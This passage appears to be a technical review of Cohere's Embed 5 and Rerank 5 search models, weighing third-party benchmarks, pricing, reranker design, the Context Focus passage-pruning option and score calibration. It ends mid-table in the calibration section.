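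A common remedy is to search in two passes. The system finds perhaps 1,000 candidates with the binary vectors in memory, then fetches more precise versions of those vectors from disk and scores the candidates again. In the table, 2,048 binary numbers take the same space as 256 int8 numbers, and only a test can settle which to use. Cohere's interface can return several formats in one call, so a developer can embed a sample once and compare the formats on the company's own queries.

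Embedding the documents is cheap compared with years of server memory. Ten million chunks of 500 tokens make five billion tokens, which cost $600 to embed with Pro or $400 with Fast. The extra $200 is easy to justify if Pro's vectors are better, since they affect every search for as long as the index is in use.

### Is it better than Embed 4 and its competitors?

Cohere reported in its launch post that Embed 5 Pro had the highest average score of any model it tested and was particularly strong on financial data, parsed PDFs and visually rich documents. Cohere's *Open Models and Regional Serving in Model Vault*, a page of release notes, adds code and multilingual search to the areas with "major gains" over Embed 4. The notes give no scores, datasets or rival models, so readers can't judge the size of the gains from them.

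The best outside evidence comes from AIMultiple, a technology research firm. Ekrem Sarı's *Embedding Models* (2026) compared 25 models on 200 questions, 50 each about annual reports, contracts, technical support and medical abstracts. A language model drafted the questions from passages in the collections, and a member of the team checked 40 of them. The collections held 341,040 passages in total, and each search covered only the passages from the question's field. The scores are nDCG@10, and the last column gives the cost of embedding all the passages and questions.

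| Model | Overall | Annual reports | Contracts | Support | Medicine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage 4 Large | 0.851 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.98 | $3.74 |
| Embed 5 Pro | 0.850 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 | $3.40 |
| Embed 5 Fast | 0.839 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.94 | $2.52 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (Google) | 0.830 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.97 | $6.68 |

Embed 4 scored 0.772. Pro beat it by 0.078 and Fast by 0.067, and both differences remained statistically significant after Sarı corrected for comparing 300 pairs of models. So both new models, including the cheaper one, improve on Embed 4, at least for short English texts.

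The ranking of the top models is much less certain. Sarı found no significant difference between Voyage 4 Large, which had a 95% confidence interval of 0.817 to 0.884, and either Embed 5 model or Gemini Embedding 2. Cohere's claim to the highest average may hold for the tests Cohere chose, but Sarı's results don't confirm a lead over Voyage.

The results don't support the emphasis on finance either. Pro came fifth on the annual reports, behind Fast, while Cohere's best results were on contracts and technical support. With 50 questions per field, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. Sarı also left out every passage longer than 256 tokens, so the test covers only paragraphs and small tables from annual reports, while Cohere may have meant whole filings. The gap of 0.010 between Pro and Fast wasn't significant, but the test had no page images, long documents or languages other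 than English, where a larger model might do better. For plain paragraphs in English, a company could index with Fast and probably never notice a difference. Sarı used the same model for documents and questions in each run, so the test doesn't show how well the recommended mix of Pro and Fast works.

Fast's price per token is a third below Pro's, but its bill was only 26% lower, which at list prices means Cohere counted about 11% more tokens for Fast on the same text. If that holds elsewhere, ten million chunks that cost $600 with Pro would cost about $445 with Fast, instead of the $400 that the per-token prices suggest. The mid-range Voyage 4 did the whole job for $1.87 and scored 0.829, so Fast isn't the obvious choice for a customer who mainly wants a low price.

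Two features of the test limit how far these scores apply to a real company. First, Sarı chose questions for which BM25 had failed to rank the answering passage in its top ten. That makes the test harder and better at telling embedding models apart, but employees also ask many questions that keyword search handles well. Second, the labels cover only the passages the questions came from and BM25's top 20 results. Of the distinct question-passage pairs in the models' top tens, 87% were unlabeled and earned no credit. Most of those passages were probably irrelevant, since few questions have more than one good answer in the labels, but some models may have missed credit for correct results.

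If a company runs a reranker afterwards, the order of the results matters less than whether the right passage is among them. Sarı measured this as recall, the share of the labelled relevant passages that appeared in the top ten. Gemini Embedding 2 reached 96.5%, Embed 5 Pro 95.9% and Voyage 4 95.8%, again without significant differences. A reranker usually receives more than ten candidates, so the shares would be higher in practice. For searches like these, price, file types or where the model can run may matter more than differences in search quality among the leading models.

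Models with downloadable weights did worse. The best one tested, Perplexity's PPLX Embed v1 4B, scored 0.741, though it cost only $0.95 to run. Sarı didn't include the newest Jina models or Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, which Cohere compared with Fast in its own test.

### Moving from Embed 4

Cohere's release notes describe a shared space only for Pro and Fast, so a company that uses Embed 4 should plan to re-embed its whole collection. Voyage's customers had to do the same when they moved from the third generation to the fourth, according to Vercel's *Voyage 4*.

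The $600 fee for re-embedding ten million chunks is the easiest part of switching from Embed 4 to Embed 5. The company has to keep the old index in service until the new one is complete, so it temporarily needs storage for both. With default settings and four-byte numbers, that is 61 GB for Embed 4 and 82 GB for Embed 5. The new index will still be a third larger than the old one unless the company chooses 1,536 numbers per vector or a more compact format. Developers who discard results below a fixed similarity also have to set that limit again, because a similarity of 0.5 may not mean the same thing with both models.

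Customers can stay with an old model only while it or a compatible one is available, because every new query needs a vector that matches the index. Cohere shut down its Embed v2 models on 4 April 2026. Customers who relied on that service still had the vectors in their Embed v2 indexes but could no longer search them with new queries. An open-weight model avoids this risk because the customer can keep a copy and run it for as long as the index is in use.

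## Rerank 5: putting search results in order

Rerank 5 sorts the rough list of candidates produced by the first search. The developer's software sends one request with the model's name, the question, the text of every candidate and the number of results wanted. Cohere's sample request contains the card-provisions question and three texts, the second of which is the credit-quality note, and sets the number of results to two. The reply lists the results from highest score to lowest, giving each one's position in the original list and its score between 0 and 1. If the model ranks the texts correctly, the note's position comes first. The software then looks up the note's text and passes it to the language model.

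Rerank 5 works behind any keyword, vector or hybrid search without re-indexing. Cohere's documentation and price list give these specifications:

| | Rerank 5 Pro | Rerank 5 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 2 billion | About 500 million |
| Longest input (question plus one document) | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Languages | More than 100, with a focus on 11 | More than 100, with a focus on 11 |
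| Price per million tokens | $0.05 | $0.02 |

Database records need some preparation. Cohere recommends converting them to YAML, a plain-text format that puts each field's name next to its value:

```
quarter: Q3
product: credit cards
change_in_provisions: +$85 million
```

If the question and a document together exceed 32,768 tokens, Cohere's service splits the document and processes it in several passes. But Cohere's *Announcing Rerank-v3.5* introduced the version of the interface that Rerank 5 uses, and by default that version cut off each document after 4,096 tokens. If that default still applies, a developer who sends a 20,000-token credit agreement without raising the limit gets a score based on the first fifth of it.

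### How a reranker produces a score

Cohere describes the architecture of Rerank 5 only as proprietary. However, the token limit applies to the question plus one document, not to the whole list. This suggests a pointwise reranker, which scores each document separately. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) also describes pairwise models, which compare two documents at a time, and listwise models, which process the whole list and output an order.

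Alibaba has published the details of a pointwise design in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026). The reranker is a language model that receives the question, one document and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the document meets the requirements. The software doesn't wait for a written answer. It takes the values $z$ that the model assigns to the two words and converts them to a probability:

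$$\text{score}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the two values are equal, the score is 0.5. If "yes" is ahead by 2, the score is 0.88.

Like embedding models, rerankers need hard negatives for training. In *Yuanbao-Reranker*, Ma (2026) used 2.75 million groups, each with one good document and three worse ones of varying difficulty. A larger teacher model helped remove unlabelled correct answers from the negatives. The training then pushed each score toward the right label and penalized pairs of documents whose scores were too close together. Ma's 4-billion-parameter model averaged 73.63 across five benchmarks, beating its 8-billion-parameter teacher's 72.68. Size is therefore a poor guide to quality, and it's plausible that Rerank 5 Fast beat Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a model 16 times as large, on all four of Cohere's headline benchmarks.

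Scoring documents one at a time is slow but fairly safe. In hev mind's *Jev has company* (2026), a test by an independent consultant, Cloudflare's Clef-flash reached an nDCG@10 of 0.498 when it scored documents separately. When it was given 30 documents at once, its score fell to 0.283, which was worse than the keyword search it was supposed to improve. But the best reranker in the same test was a listwise model, which ranks the whole list together, from the search company Mixedbread.

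### What Cohere's tests found

Cohere tested Rerank 5 on 46 datasets from four benchmarks and scored the results with RCP-nDCG@10. Pro came first on 39 datasets and second on four others.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Pro's lead over the strongest outside model |
|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT | 12 | 5.8 (over Voyage AI Rerank 3) |
| nanoMTEB | 13 | 3.4 |
| BEIR | 13 | 1.8 |
| ViDoRe V3 | 8 | 1.6 |

For a query with one relevant document, moving that document from second place to first adds 37 points to the score. A 1.6-point lead is therefore equivalent to making that move in about one query in 23. A language model given the top five results would receive the document either way.

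The difference is large enough to matter on BRIGHT, where Pro scored 82.2, compared with 76.4 for Voyage's model and 69.8 for Rerank 4 Pro. The 12.4-point gain over Rerank 4 Pro was the largest across the four benchmarks.

Reasoning matters so much on BRIGHT because the document that answers a question may share few words with it. Suppose the bank employee asks why card provisions rose even though fewer customers were paying late. The answer might be in a memo from the bank's economists, who now expect unemployment to reach 6% next year. Banks base provisions on expected losses, and people who lose their jobs often stop paying their card bills. The memo shares almost no words with the question, while a glossary entry on card provisions and late payments shares most of them but doesn't explain the rise. A reranker has to infer the connection between unemployment and provisions to rank the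 memo first, and newer language models are generally better at this.

Easier searches also leave less room for improvement. In Cohere's test on text from PDFs, Rerank 4 Pro already scored 88.3. Rerank 5 Pro scored 89.9, Rerank 5 Fast scored 88.5 and Voyage AI Rerank 3 scored 88.4. The scores are averages over 47 datasets, so the order may well be right, but few users would notice the 1.5-point difference between Rerank 5 Pro and Voyage AI's model.

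Cohere also emphasizes finance. Pro led on financial pages in ViDoRe, on numerical questions about financial reports and on BRIGHT's economics questions. Its lead over Voyage was widest on the economics questions, at 9.6 points, but these come from an online forum, so that lead probably reflects reasoning ability more than skill with company accounts.

Cohere's internal language tests cover 20 languages and 74 datasets. Pro ranked first in 14 of the 19 languages other than English. Cohere published these scores for six of them:

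| Language | Rerank 5 Pro | Rerank 5 Fast | Rerank 4 Pro | Voyage AI Rerank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 91.2 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| French | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| German | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| Arabic | 89.7 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Japanese | 89.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 86.7 |
| Korean | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

In Japanese, Pro scored only 0.1 points higher than its predecessor. Fast beat Rerank 4 Pro on all four headline benchmarks but scored 2.5 points lower in Japanese.

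### How strong the competition was

Cohere's *RCP-nDCG@10*, published three weeks before Rerank 5, reports that the company optimized its new search models against the metric. That could mean Cohere trained Rerank 5 on the metric's labels, or only used the metric to choose among versions. Either way, Rerank 5 had an advantage over its competitors. Schmidt and colleagues advise testing on other labels in such cases.

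Cohere did publish one such check, using two sets of human relevance judgments that it says no model was trained on, one from a panel of graders and one from NIST. Pro and Fast came first and second on both sets by average precision, which measures how consistently a ranking puts useful documents above the rest. This is better evidence of real improvement than the headline scores, although the announcement doesn't give the size of the lead.

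The announcement's text names two Voyage models and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 series as competitors. It doesn't mention ZeroEntropy, whose rerankers took the top two places on NanoBEIR under the same metric.

Voyage AI Rerank 3 also trailed other models in hev mind's *Reranking just got cheaper* (2026), which reordered BM25's top 30 results on three BEIR datasets and used ordinary nDCG@10. Models from Perplexity and Mixedbread both scored 0.511, and Voyage's scored 0.504. The cost per 1,000 searches was $0.20 for Perplexity, an estimated $0.27 for Mixedbread and $0.50 for Voyage. The only Cohere model tested was Rerank 3.5, from December 2024, which scored about 0.486. Rerank 5 Pro costs the same per token as Voyage AI Rerank 3, according to CloudPrice, so it would also cost about $0.50 per 1,000 searches. To be worth that price, it would have to rank noticeably better than the Perplexity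 and Mixedbread models, but Cohere's announcement doesn't compare it with either.

### Text only, and no custom instructions

Rerank 5 accepts only text, but Cohere reports that it leads on ViDoRe V3, a benchmark of visual documents. This is possible because the benchmark also supplies the pages as text. In *ViDoRe V3*, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) tested text models on Markdown that NVIDIA's software had extracted from each page. Cohere must also have used extracted text, but it doesn't say which. For its separate PDF test, it extracted the text with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Results on ViDoRe V3 therefore depend on the extraction as well as the reranker, and Rerank 5 can't use a chart's content if it is missing from the text.

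Working from text isn't necessarily a disadvantage. Loison and Macé's team added a reranker to a text search and to an image search, both built on the same Jina embedding model. ZeroEntropy's zerank-2 raised the text search's score from 50.4 to 63.6. Jina's image reranker raised the image search's score only from 57.6 to 57.8, and made results worse on four of the ten datasets.

Image rerankers have improved since those tests, which date from January 2026. In *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026), a Qwen3.8 model improved on the embedding model's order in all 14 tasks from earlier versions of ViDoRe, raising the score on one set of sustainability reports from 64 to 82. The smallest Gemma 4 model tested made the order worse in all 14. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presents open NVIDIA rerankers that can score a page's text, its image or both together. They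 led the reranking leaderboard for ViDoRe v3.1 at the end of November. A company with many charts or technical drawings should include image rerankers in its comparison.

Developers also can't give Rerank 5 instructions that change what counts as relevant. A bank could instruct Qwen3-VL-Reranker to treat only the current policy as relevant. To get the same result with Rerank 5, the developer would have to remove old policies by date before reranking, which works only if the dates are available and reliable.

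### Choosing between Pro and Fast

A search with 100 candidates of 1,000 tokens each costs $0.005 with Pro and $0.002 with Fast. Cohere measured Fast at 187 documents per second on one A100, 2.9 times Pro's rate. At those speeds, the search takes roughly 1.6 seconds of GPU time with Pro and 0.5 seconds with Fast.

| | Pro | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| One search | $0.005, 1.6 seconds | $0.002, 0.5 seconds |
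| An agent's task with 30 searches | $0.15, 47 seconds | $0.06, 16 seconds |
| One million searches | $5,000, about 18 days | $2,000, about 6 days |

A request can take longer than the GPU time it uses when it shares the chip with other requests. Cohere measured throughput with eight requests in progress at once, each with 96 documents. At the reported rates, an average request would have taken about four seconds with Fast and twelve with Pro. A company that runs the models on its own hardware needs enough chips to handle its busiest hour.

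Pro makes sense for difficult questions and for searches where a person will act on the answer. Fast is the better default for agents that search many times per task, since a missed document can often turn up in a later search. For $0.005, Pro can score 100 candidates and Fast can score 250, so Fast may also help if the first search often ranks the right document below 100th.

Billing also changes for customers moving from Rerank 4 Pro. Rerank 4 Pro costs $0.0025 per search, according to CloudPrice, and Vercel explains that the cost depends on the number of calls, not document length. A search with Rerank 5 Pro costs the same at 50,000 tokens, 40% less for 100 chunks of 300 tokens, and twice as much for 100 chunks of 1,000 tokens.

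Reranking very long candidate lists becomes expensive under the new prices. In *Question's Gambit*, Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) used Rerank 4 Pro to score about 2,500 candidates for each question before an agent began its own searches. They reported that reranking cost $0.025 and took 5 to 15 seconds per question. At 1,000 tokens per document, the same step would cost $0.125 with Rerank 5 Pro or $0.05 with Fast.

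Reranking can also save time later, because the language model has less text to process if it receives only the best results. In *RAGMark* (2026), reranking ten documents took 24 milliseconds and cut the wait for an 8-billion-parameter model's first word from 322 to 165 milliseconds. That saving would offset only part of the half second that Fast needs for 100 long candidates.

### When reranking helps and when it hurts

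Reranking can make a large difference to search agents. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that searched with BM25. Adding a 3-billion-parameter reranker to reorder the top 50 results raised the agent's accuracy from about 57% to 69% and reduced its searches by 11%. In Cohere's agent test, reranking raised accuracy by only three points. Longer candidate lists had diminishing returns for Meng's agent. Going from 10 to 20 candidates raised accuracy by 6.8% in relative terms, and going from 20 to 50 added another 2.2%.

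Hamidi Rad and colleagues found even higher accuracy with an opening search that split each question into clues, searched for each clue separately and used Rerank 4 Pro to score the combined results against the full question. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.5% for their agent, which ran on GPT-5.5. The gain can't be attributed to the reranker alone, because the researchers also changed the searches. Their analysis of the remaining 79 errors still suggests that order matters. The searches failed to return a document containing the answer in only three cases. In 44 cases they returned one, but the agent never looked at a preview of it.

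The benefit also depends on the documents. In hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026), a model from OpenAI raised BM25's score from 0.234 to 0.355 on financial questions and from 0.667 to 0.751 on scientific claims. It did not clearly improve the score on NFCorpus, a collection about nutrition and medicine.

A reranker is also unlikely to help if it relies on the same information as the first search. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found little effect from a reranker that compared embeddings, as the first search did. Rerankers usually process the question and document together. If Rerank 5 does too, it should avoid this problem.

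Even a good reranker can make a system worse. *When Rerankers Work Together* (Rui, 2026) tested combinations in which a lightweight model selected passages and a heavier reranker ordered them. Some combinations beat the heavier reranker alone but did worse than the lightweight model alone, so adding the heavier reranker had made the results worse. Microsoft (2026), which offers Rerank 5 through its Foundry service, advises customers to evaluate Pro and Fast on their own queries and documents. Rui's results are a good reason to include the existing search without a reranker in that comparison.

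## Context Focus: sending only the relevant passages

Rerank 5's Context Focus option returns the relevant passages of each document, so the developer's software can send only those to the language model. Even when Rerank 5 ranks the right document first, much of that document can be useless to the model. In the credit-quality note from Cohere's example, only the last sentence answers the question about card provisions.

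### The request and the reply

Context Focus is off by default. A developer turns it on by adding one field to an ordinary Rerank 5 request. Cohere's sample code, reproduced by Releasebot, uses these settings:

```
"relevant_spans": {"mode": "enabled", "threshold": 0.4, "max_spans": 10}
```

A span is a continuous stretch of text. The threshold is the lowest score a span can have and still be kept, so a higher threshold removes more text. The last setting caps the number of spans per document.

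For each span, the reply gives a score and two character positions, the start and the end. If the model picked out exactly the last sentence of the note, the result would look like this (the positions are correct for Cohere's text, but the two scores are invented):

```
{"index": 1, "relevance_score": 0.93,
 "relevant_spans": [{"start": 211, "end": 268, "score": 0.88}]}
```

The index is 1 because counting starts at 0 and the note is the second document. The software extracts the text between the two positions, "Card provisions rose $85 million on higher delinquencies." This shortens the note by 79%, from 268 characters to 57.

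But "Q3" appears only in the note's heading, so a language model comparing several quarters couldn't tell from the sentence alone which one the figure belongs to. Because the positions refer to the original document, the software can use them to add back the heading or neighboring sentences and to highlight the passage for the employee.

If no passage reaches the threshold, the result has no spans, even when the document ranks high. The developer must then either drop the document or send all of it.

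### How one model can rank and prune

Cohere doesn't explain how Context Focus works. It says only that one call produces both the document scores and the passages.

The best-known published method is *Provence*, by Chirkova, Formal and colleagues at Naver Labs Europe (2025). Carlos Lassance, whom Cohere lists as a key contributor to Rerank 5, co-developed the reranker that Provence's training started from. A similar design in Rerank 5 is therefore plausible, but Cohere hasn't confirmed it.

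A typical cross-encoder computes a vector for every token of the question and the document, but calculates the relevance score only from the vector of a special token at the start. Provence adds a second, small output layer that turns each document token's vector into a probability that the token is worth keeping. The network has already computed these vectors for the ranking, so pruning adds almost no computation.

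To train the second layer, the researchers needed labels for individual sentences. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question and a passage with numbered sentences, and told it to answer only from the passage and cite the sentences it used. Cited sentences became examples of text to keep, and the others became examples of text to remove. The questions were 370,000 web searches from the MS MARCO collection, with the top five passages for each. For one question and passage, the loss is

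$$L=-\sum_{k}\log P(y_k)+\lambda\,(s-z_0)^2$$

where $P(y_k)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of token $k$. The second term keeps the model's ranking score $z_0$ close to the original reranker's score $s$, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.05. Ranking quality hardly changed, with an average nDCG@10 on BEIR of 55.4 before the training and 55.9 after it.

When a question comes in, the software compares each token's probability with a threshold and keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass. The number of sentences kept isn't fixed, so a passage can keep all of them or none. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, Provence removed 50% to 80% of the text, depending on the dataset, with little or no loss in answer quality. Removing about half the text roughly doubled the answering model's speed when it handled many requests at once, and made it 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on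 single requests.

Some older pruning methods score each sentence separately, which fails when sentences depend on each other. For example, "They rose $85 million" is useless without the previous sentence, which says what rose. *XProvence* (Mohamed, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2026) extended Provence to more than 100 languages. It did better than DSLR, one of the older methods, on three of four benchmarks. The exception was a benchmark of questions about products in online shops.

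XProvence removed 40% to 60% of the text without loss on the two benchmarks that used search results from Wikipedia. It removed less on the other two, which supply a passage already known to be relevant. A company that cuts its documents into short, well-targeted chunks should likewise expect smaller savings from Context Focus than one that indexes long sections.

Provence processes one passage at a time, so if five documents repeat the $85 million figure, it may keep all five copies. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) could reduce this repetition by using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A sentence's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the answer, over every order in which the sentences could be added. A second copy of a fact adds little once the first is present, so the copies split the fact's value between them. The method estimates these values from sentence embeddings,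 using a network of only 3 million parameters.

### Why shorter results save more in an agent

An agent's software resends the whole conversation with every call, so long results are especially expensive in long tasks. If an agent runs forty searches that return 3,000 tokens each, the results total 120,000 tokens, but the model processes 2.46 million tokens across all the calls. Cutting each result in half saves 1.23 million.

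Removing a 1,000-token passage saves 40,000 tokens if it comes from the first of forty searches, but only 1,000 if it comes from the last. Trimming text before it enters the conversation also preserves the provider's cache. If the software shortened old results later, the cache would no longer match and the model would have to process much of the conversation again. AdaCoM, the system in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), also trims early. When its agent opens a Wikipedia article, AdaCoM extracts the relevant sentences before the agent takes its next step.

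The number of searches matters even more than the length of each result. Suppose trimming cuts each result from 3,000 tokens to 2,000, but the agent misses something and makes 49 searches instead of 40. The total is then 2.45 million tokens, about the same as without trimming.

Context Focus depends on reranking, so it saves money only when it cuts the language model's bill by more than the reranking costs. Scoring 100 candidates of 1,000 tokens each with Rerank 5 Pro costs $0.005. If Context Focus removes half the text in the top five, the language model processes 2,500 fewer tokens. For a single question, that covers the reranking cost only if the language model charges at least $2 per million input tokens. In a task with forty searches, the reranking costs $0.20 and the model processes 2.05 million fewer tokens, so the break-even price is about $0.10 per million. If the provider charges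 a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the break-even price is about $0.68 per million.

### What a single question loses

Cohere first tested Context Focus on 30 question-answering datasets, with up to 500 questions from each and one search per question. Each reranker chose its best five documents from the same 50 candidates. Rerank 5 then removed text with Context Focus at a range of thresholds, while the competing models used their own compressors. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answered from the remaining text, and Qwen3.5-35B graded the answers.

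| Retrieved text removed | Loss in average grade | Answer quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 points | 96% |
| Three quarters | 7 points | 87% |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the score with the full text, which must have been only about 54 points, since losing 7 points left 87% of it. Removing the first half of the text lowered the score by 2 points, and removing the next quarter lowered it by another 5, so each token removed in the second step reduced the score about five times as much. Cohere says customers can cut the text to a tenth of its original length, but doesn't say how much quality they would lose.

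Halving the text thus does little harm on average, but the test doesn't show how much of that result is due to Context Focus. Five documents on one subject often repeat each other, so sending only the best two or three might also have done little harm. Cohere's description of the test doesn't include that comparison.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included a simple baseline of this kind, which deleted random sentences. The study used 300 short paragraphs, each with several questions, and had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna select the sentences needed for one question. With a quarter of the tokens left, accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher when sentences were chosen by relevance than when they were deleted at random. Even so, in a similar run that kept a quarter of the sentences, accuracy was 77%, compared with 89% for the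 full paragraph. Those paragraphs had at most 20 sentences, so they probably contained less filler than five retrieved documents.

### The test with a search agent

Cohere then tested Context Focus with the search agent described earlier, on the same 850 questions from 17 datasets. It added one component at a time:

| Search setup | Accuracy | Tokens per task (BM25 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46% | 100 |
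| Reordered by Rerank 5 Pro | 49% | About 99 |
| With Context Focus at 0.1, the default | 57% | About 80 |
| With Context Focus at 0.4 | 58% | 65 |

The 8-point gain from turning on Context Focus is very unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error for the difference between two separate samples of 850 questions would be about 2.4 points, less than a third of the gain. The gain also appeared at the default threshold, so Cohere didn't have to search for a setting that produced it.

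The 3-point gain from reranking alone is less certain. All four setups answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than the 2.4 points suggest. The standard error is then

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy and $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two setups got right. If $d$ were 20%, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the gain from reranking would be on the border of statistical significance. Cohere hasn't published $d$. The 1-point difference between the two thresholds is too small to mean anything, so the reason to choose 0.4 is the lower token count.

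Six of the datasets test deep search, in which an agent has to combine facts from many documents. On these, the full setup at 0.4 raised accuracy from 39% to 52% compared with BM25, and used 41% fewer tokens. The accuracy gain is again more than three standard errors, even with only 300 questions. Cohere reports improvements on all six datasets, but it used only 50 questions from each, so the size of any single improvement is very uncertain. One of them, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, according to *CORE* (2026), so Cohere used about 6% of its questions. Cohere's averages imply that accuracy also rose on the other 11 datasets, from about 50% to 61%.

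The largest saving Cohere reports, 41%, is an average over six benchmarks, so the saving was probably larger on some tasks and smaller on others. It compares the full setup with plain keyword search. For a customer who already uses Rerank 5 Pro, the relevant figure is the 34% that Context Focus saved across all 17 datasets.

Cohere counted every input, output and reasoning token, including cached ones. Providers usually charge more for output and less for cached input, so a customer's bill may fall by a larger or smaller percentage than the token count.

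### Why less text could raise accuracy

Removing text lowered answer quality in the single-question test but raised the agent's accuracy, possibly because irrelevant text does more harm in a long task. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that related but irrelevant documents make a language model's answers worse, whereas a person would skip them. A mortgage report that mentions provisions for the same quarter is a typical example. In the single-question test, the model had at most five documents. After twenty searches, an agent can have a hundred, and most of them will be related to the question without answering it.

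*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), another agent study, found a smaller effect in the same direction. It presents Sieve, a search system that controls how much text enters the conversation. Compared with the best conventional setup on each of three collections, Sieve used 21% to 51% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.1 points. Setups that used more text were not consistently more accurate.

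Some of Cohere's 8-point gain may therefore also come from better snippets, not just from less noise. Cohere says it followed the evaluation setup of *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025). In the version of that benchmark used in the AdaCoM study, a search returns only snippets, and the agent has a second tool for opening a full document. Cohere's agent had no second tool. If its search returned, say, only the first few paragraphs of each document when Context Focus was off, the agent could not read anything further down. Context Focus could select passages from anywhere in the document, including a last sentence like the one about card provisions.

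Cohere doesn't say how much of each document the agent received in each run. This matters because a company that already sends its agent complete, short chunks would not get that part of the gain.

### What trimming can lose

Cohere recommends Context Focus for targeted questions. Summarizing the credit-quality note requires the whole note, because every sentence is relevant and a selection would distort the summary. The cap on spans can also leave out relevant text if, for example, an employee asks for every loan covenant in a contract that has 14 and the limit is 10 spans.

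Cohere also warns that tables, forms and code split less cleanly than prose. A table row that reads "Cards, 85" is unclear without its column heading, such as "change in provisions, $ million". A line of code may depend on a definition a hundred lines earlier. Developers can send the whole table whenever a span falls inside one.

Omissions from prose can be harder to notice. Suppose the next sentence in the note said that $30 million of the increase came from a one-off change in accounting method. That sentence doesn't mention cards or provisions, so it might score below the threshold. The language model would then report the $85 million correctly, with a correct citation, but leave out the accounting change, which alters what the figure means. Including a sentence or two on either side of each span lowers this risk and adds only a few tokens. For contracts and regulations, where exceptions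 often appear in a separate clause, it's safer to send the full section.

A sentence's position may also affect whether it is kept. Chirkova and colleagues inserted answers at random places in Wikipedia passages, and Provence usually found them unless they were at the very beginning or end. The researchers attributed this to a lack of such examples in the training data. Rerank 5 may not share the weakness, but customers whose documents begin with a summary or end with a conclusion can easily test for it.

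Agents face a further problem, because Context Focus selects text for the current search and the agent may need something else later. After the question about card provisions, the employee might ask how much the bank has lent against office properties. The note gives the figure, $2.1 billion, but Context Focus would probably have removed it. Yao and colleagues measured this effect by testing shortened paragraphs on questions other than the one used to shorten them. On average, the selected text was no better than random sentences. It was 4.3 points better when the new question relied on some of the same evidence, and 2.9 points worse when it didn't.

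However, the harm depends on the task. In recorded agent runs whose later steps needed exact identifiers, such as order numbers, selected sentences worked better than random ones. An agent can also search again with the new question, and Context Focus will then select different sentences from the same note. This takes an extra search, and the agent has to recognize that it needs one. A tool for opening the full document would be useful for long tasks.

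### Which platforms support it

Developers can get Rerank 5 from several providers, but Context Focus may not work on all of them. Cohere's documentation lists the option only for the Cohere API. Microsoft presents it as part of Rerank 5 in Foundry and advises customers to measure its effect on answers, token use and response times. Cohere's release notes list Amazon SageMaker and Model Vault among the platforms for Rerank 5 but don't say whether Context Focus works there, and its notice about OpenRouter doesn't mention the option. All North users have access to Rerank 5, but Cohere hasn't said whether North uses Context Focus to trim search results.

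A developer can find out by sending the card-provisions example with a very low threshold. With a higher threshold, a reply without spans could just mean that no passage scored high enough.

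## Relevance scores that read as probabilities

Rerank 5 gives each document a score between 0 and 1, as Cohere's older rerankers did. The older scores were useful mainly for sorting. Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank*, which now covers Rerank 5 too, still tells developers to rely on the order of the results, because the scores depend on the query and the passages sent with it. A document that scores 0.91 isn't necessarily twice as relevant as one that scores 0.04. For developers who want a cutoff, the page recommends pairing 30 to 50 typical queries with documents that are only just relevant and averaging the scores.

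A cutoff found this way can fail with the next model. Pinecone, a database company that hosts Cohere's rerankers, has used Rerank 4 Fast to answer requests for Rerank 3.5 since 31 August 2026. It warned customers that the two models' scores aren't comparable and told them to re-tune any fixed threshold. If a developer missed the notice and kept only documents scoring above 0.3, their code could have started selecting different documents even though they hadn't changed it.

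Scores differ between models partly because of how rerankers are trained. Like embedding models, many are trained with a loss that only compares documents for the same query. Adding 5 to every raw score leaves that loss unchanged, so training sets the order within a query but not the level of the scores. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) also attributes miscalibrated scores partly to how training data is sampled, and describes a separate layer that LinkedIn fits afterwards to turn the scores into probabilities.

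Cohere presents Rerank 5's scores as calibrated from the start, so a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance that the document is useful.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the documents it scores around 0.7, about 70% are useful, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort documents into bins by score and compare each bin's average score $\bar{s}_b$ with the share of its documents that people judged useful, $u_b$:

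$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar{s}_b-u_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of documents in the bin and $N$ is the total. Take 100 documents in three bins:

| Scores | Documents | Average score | Share useful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
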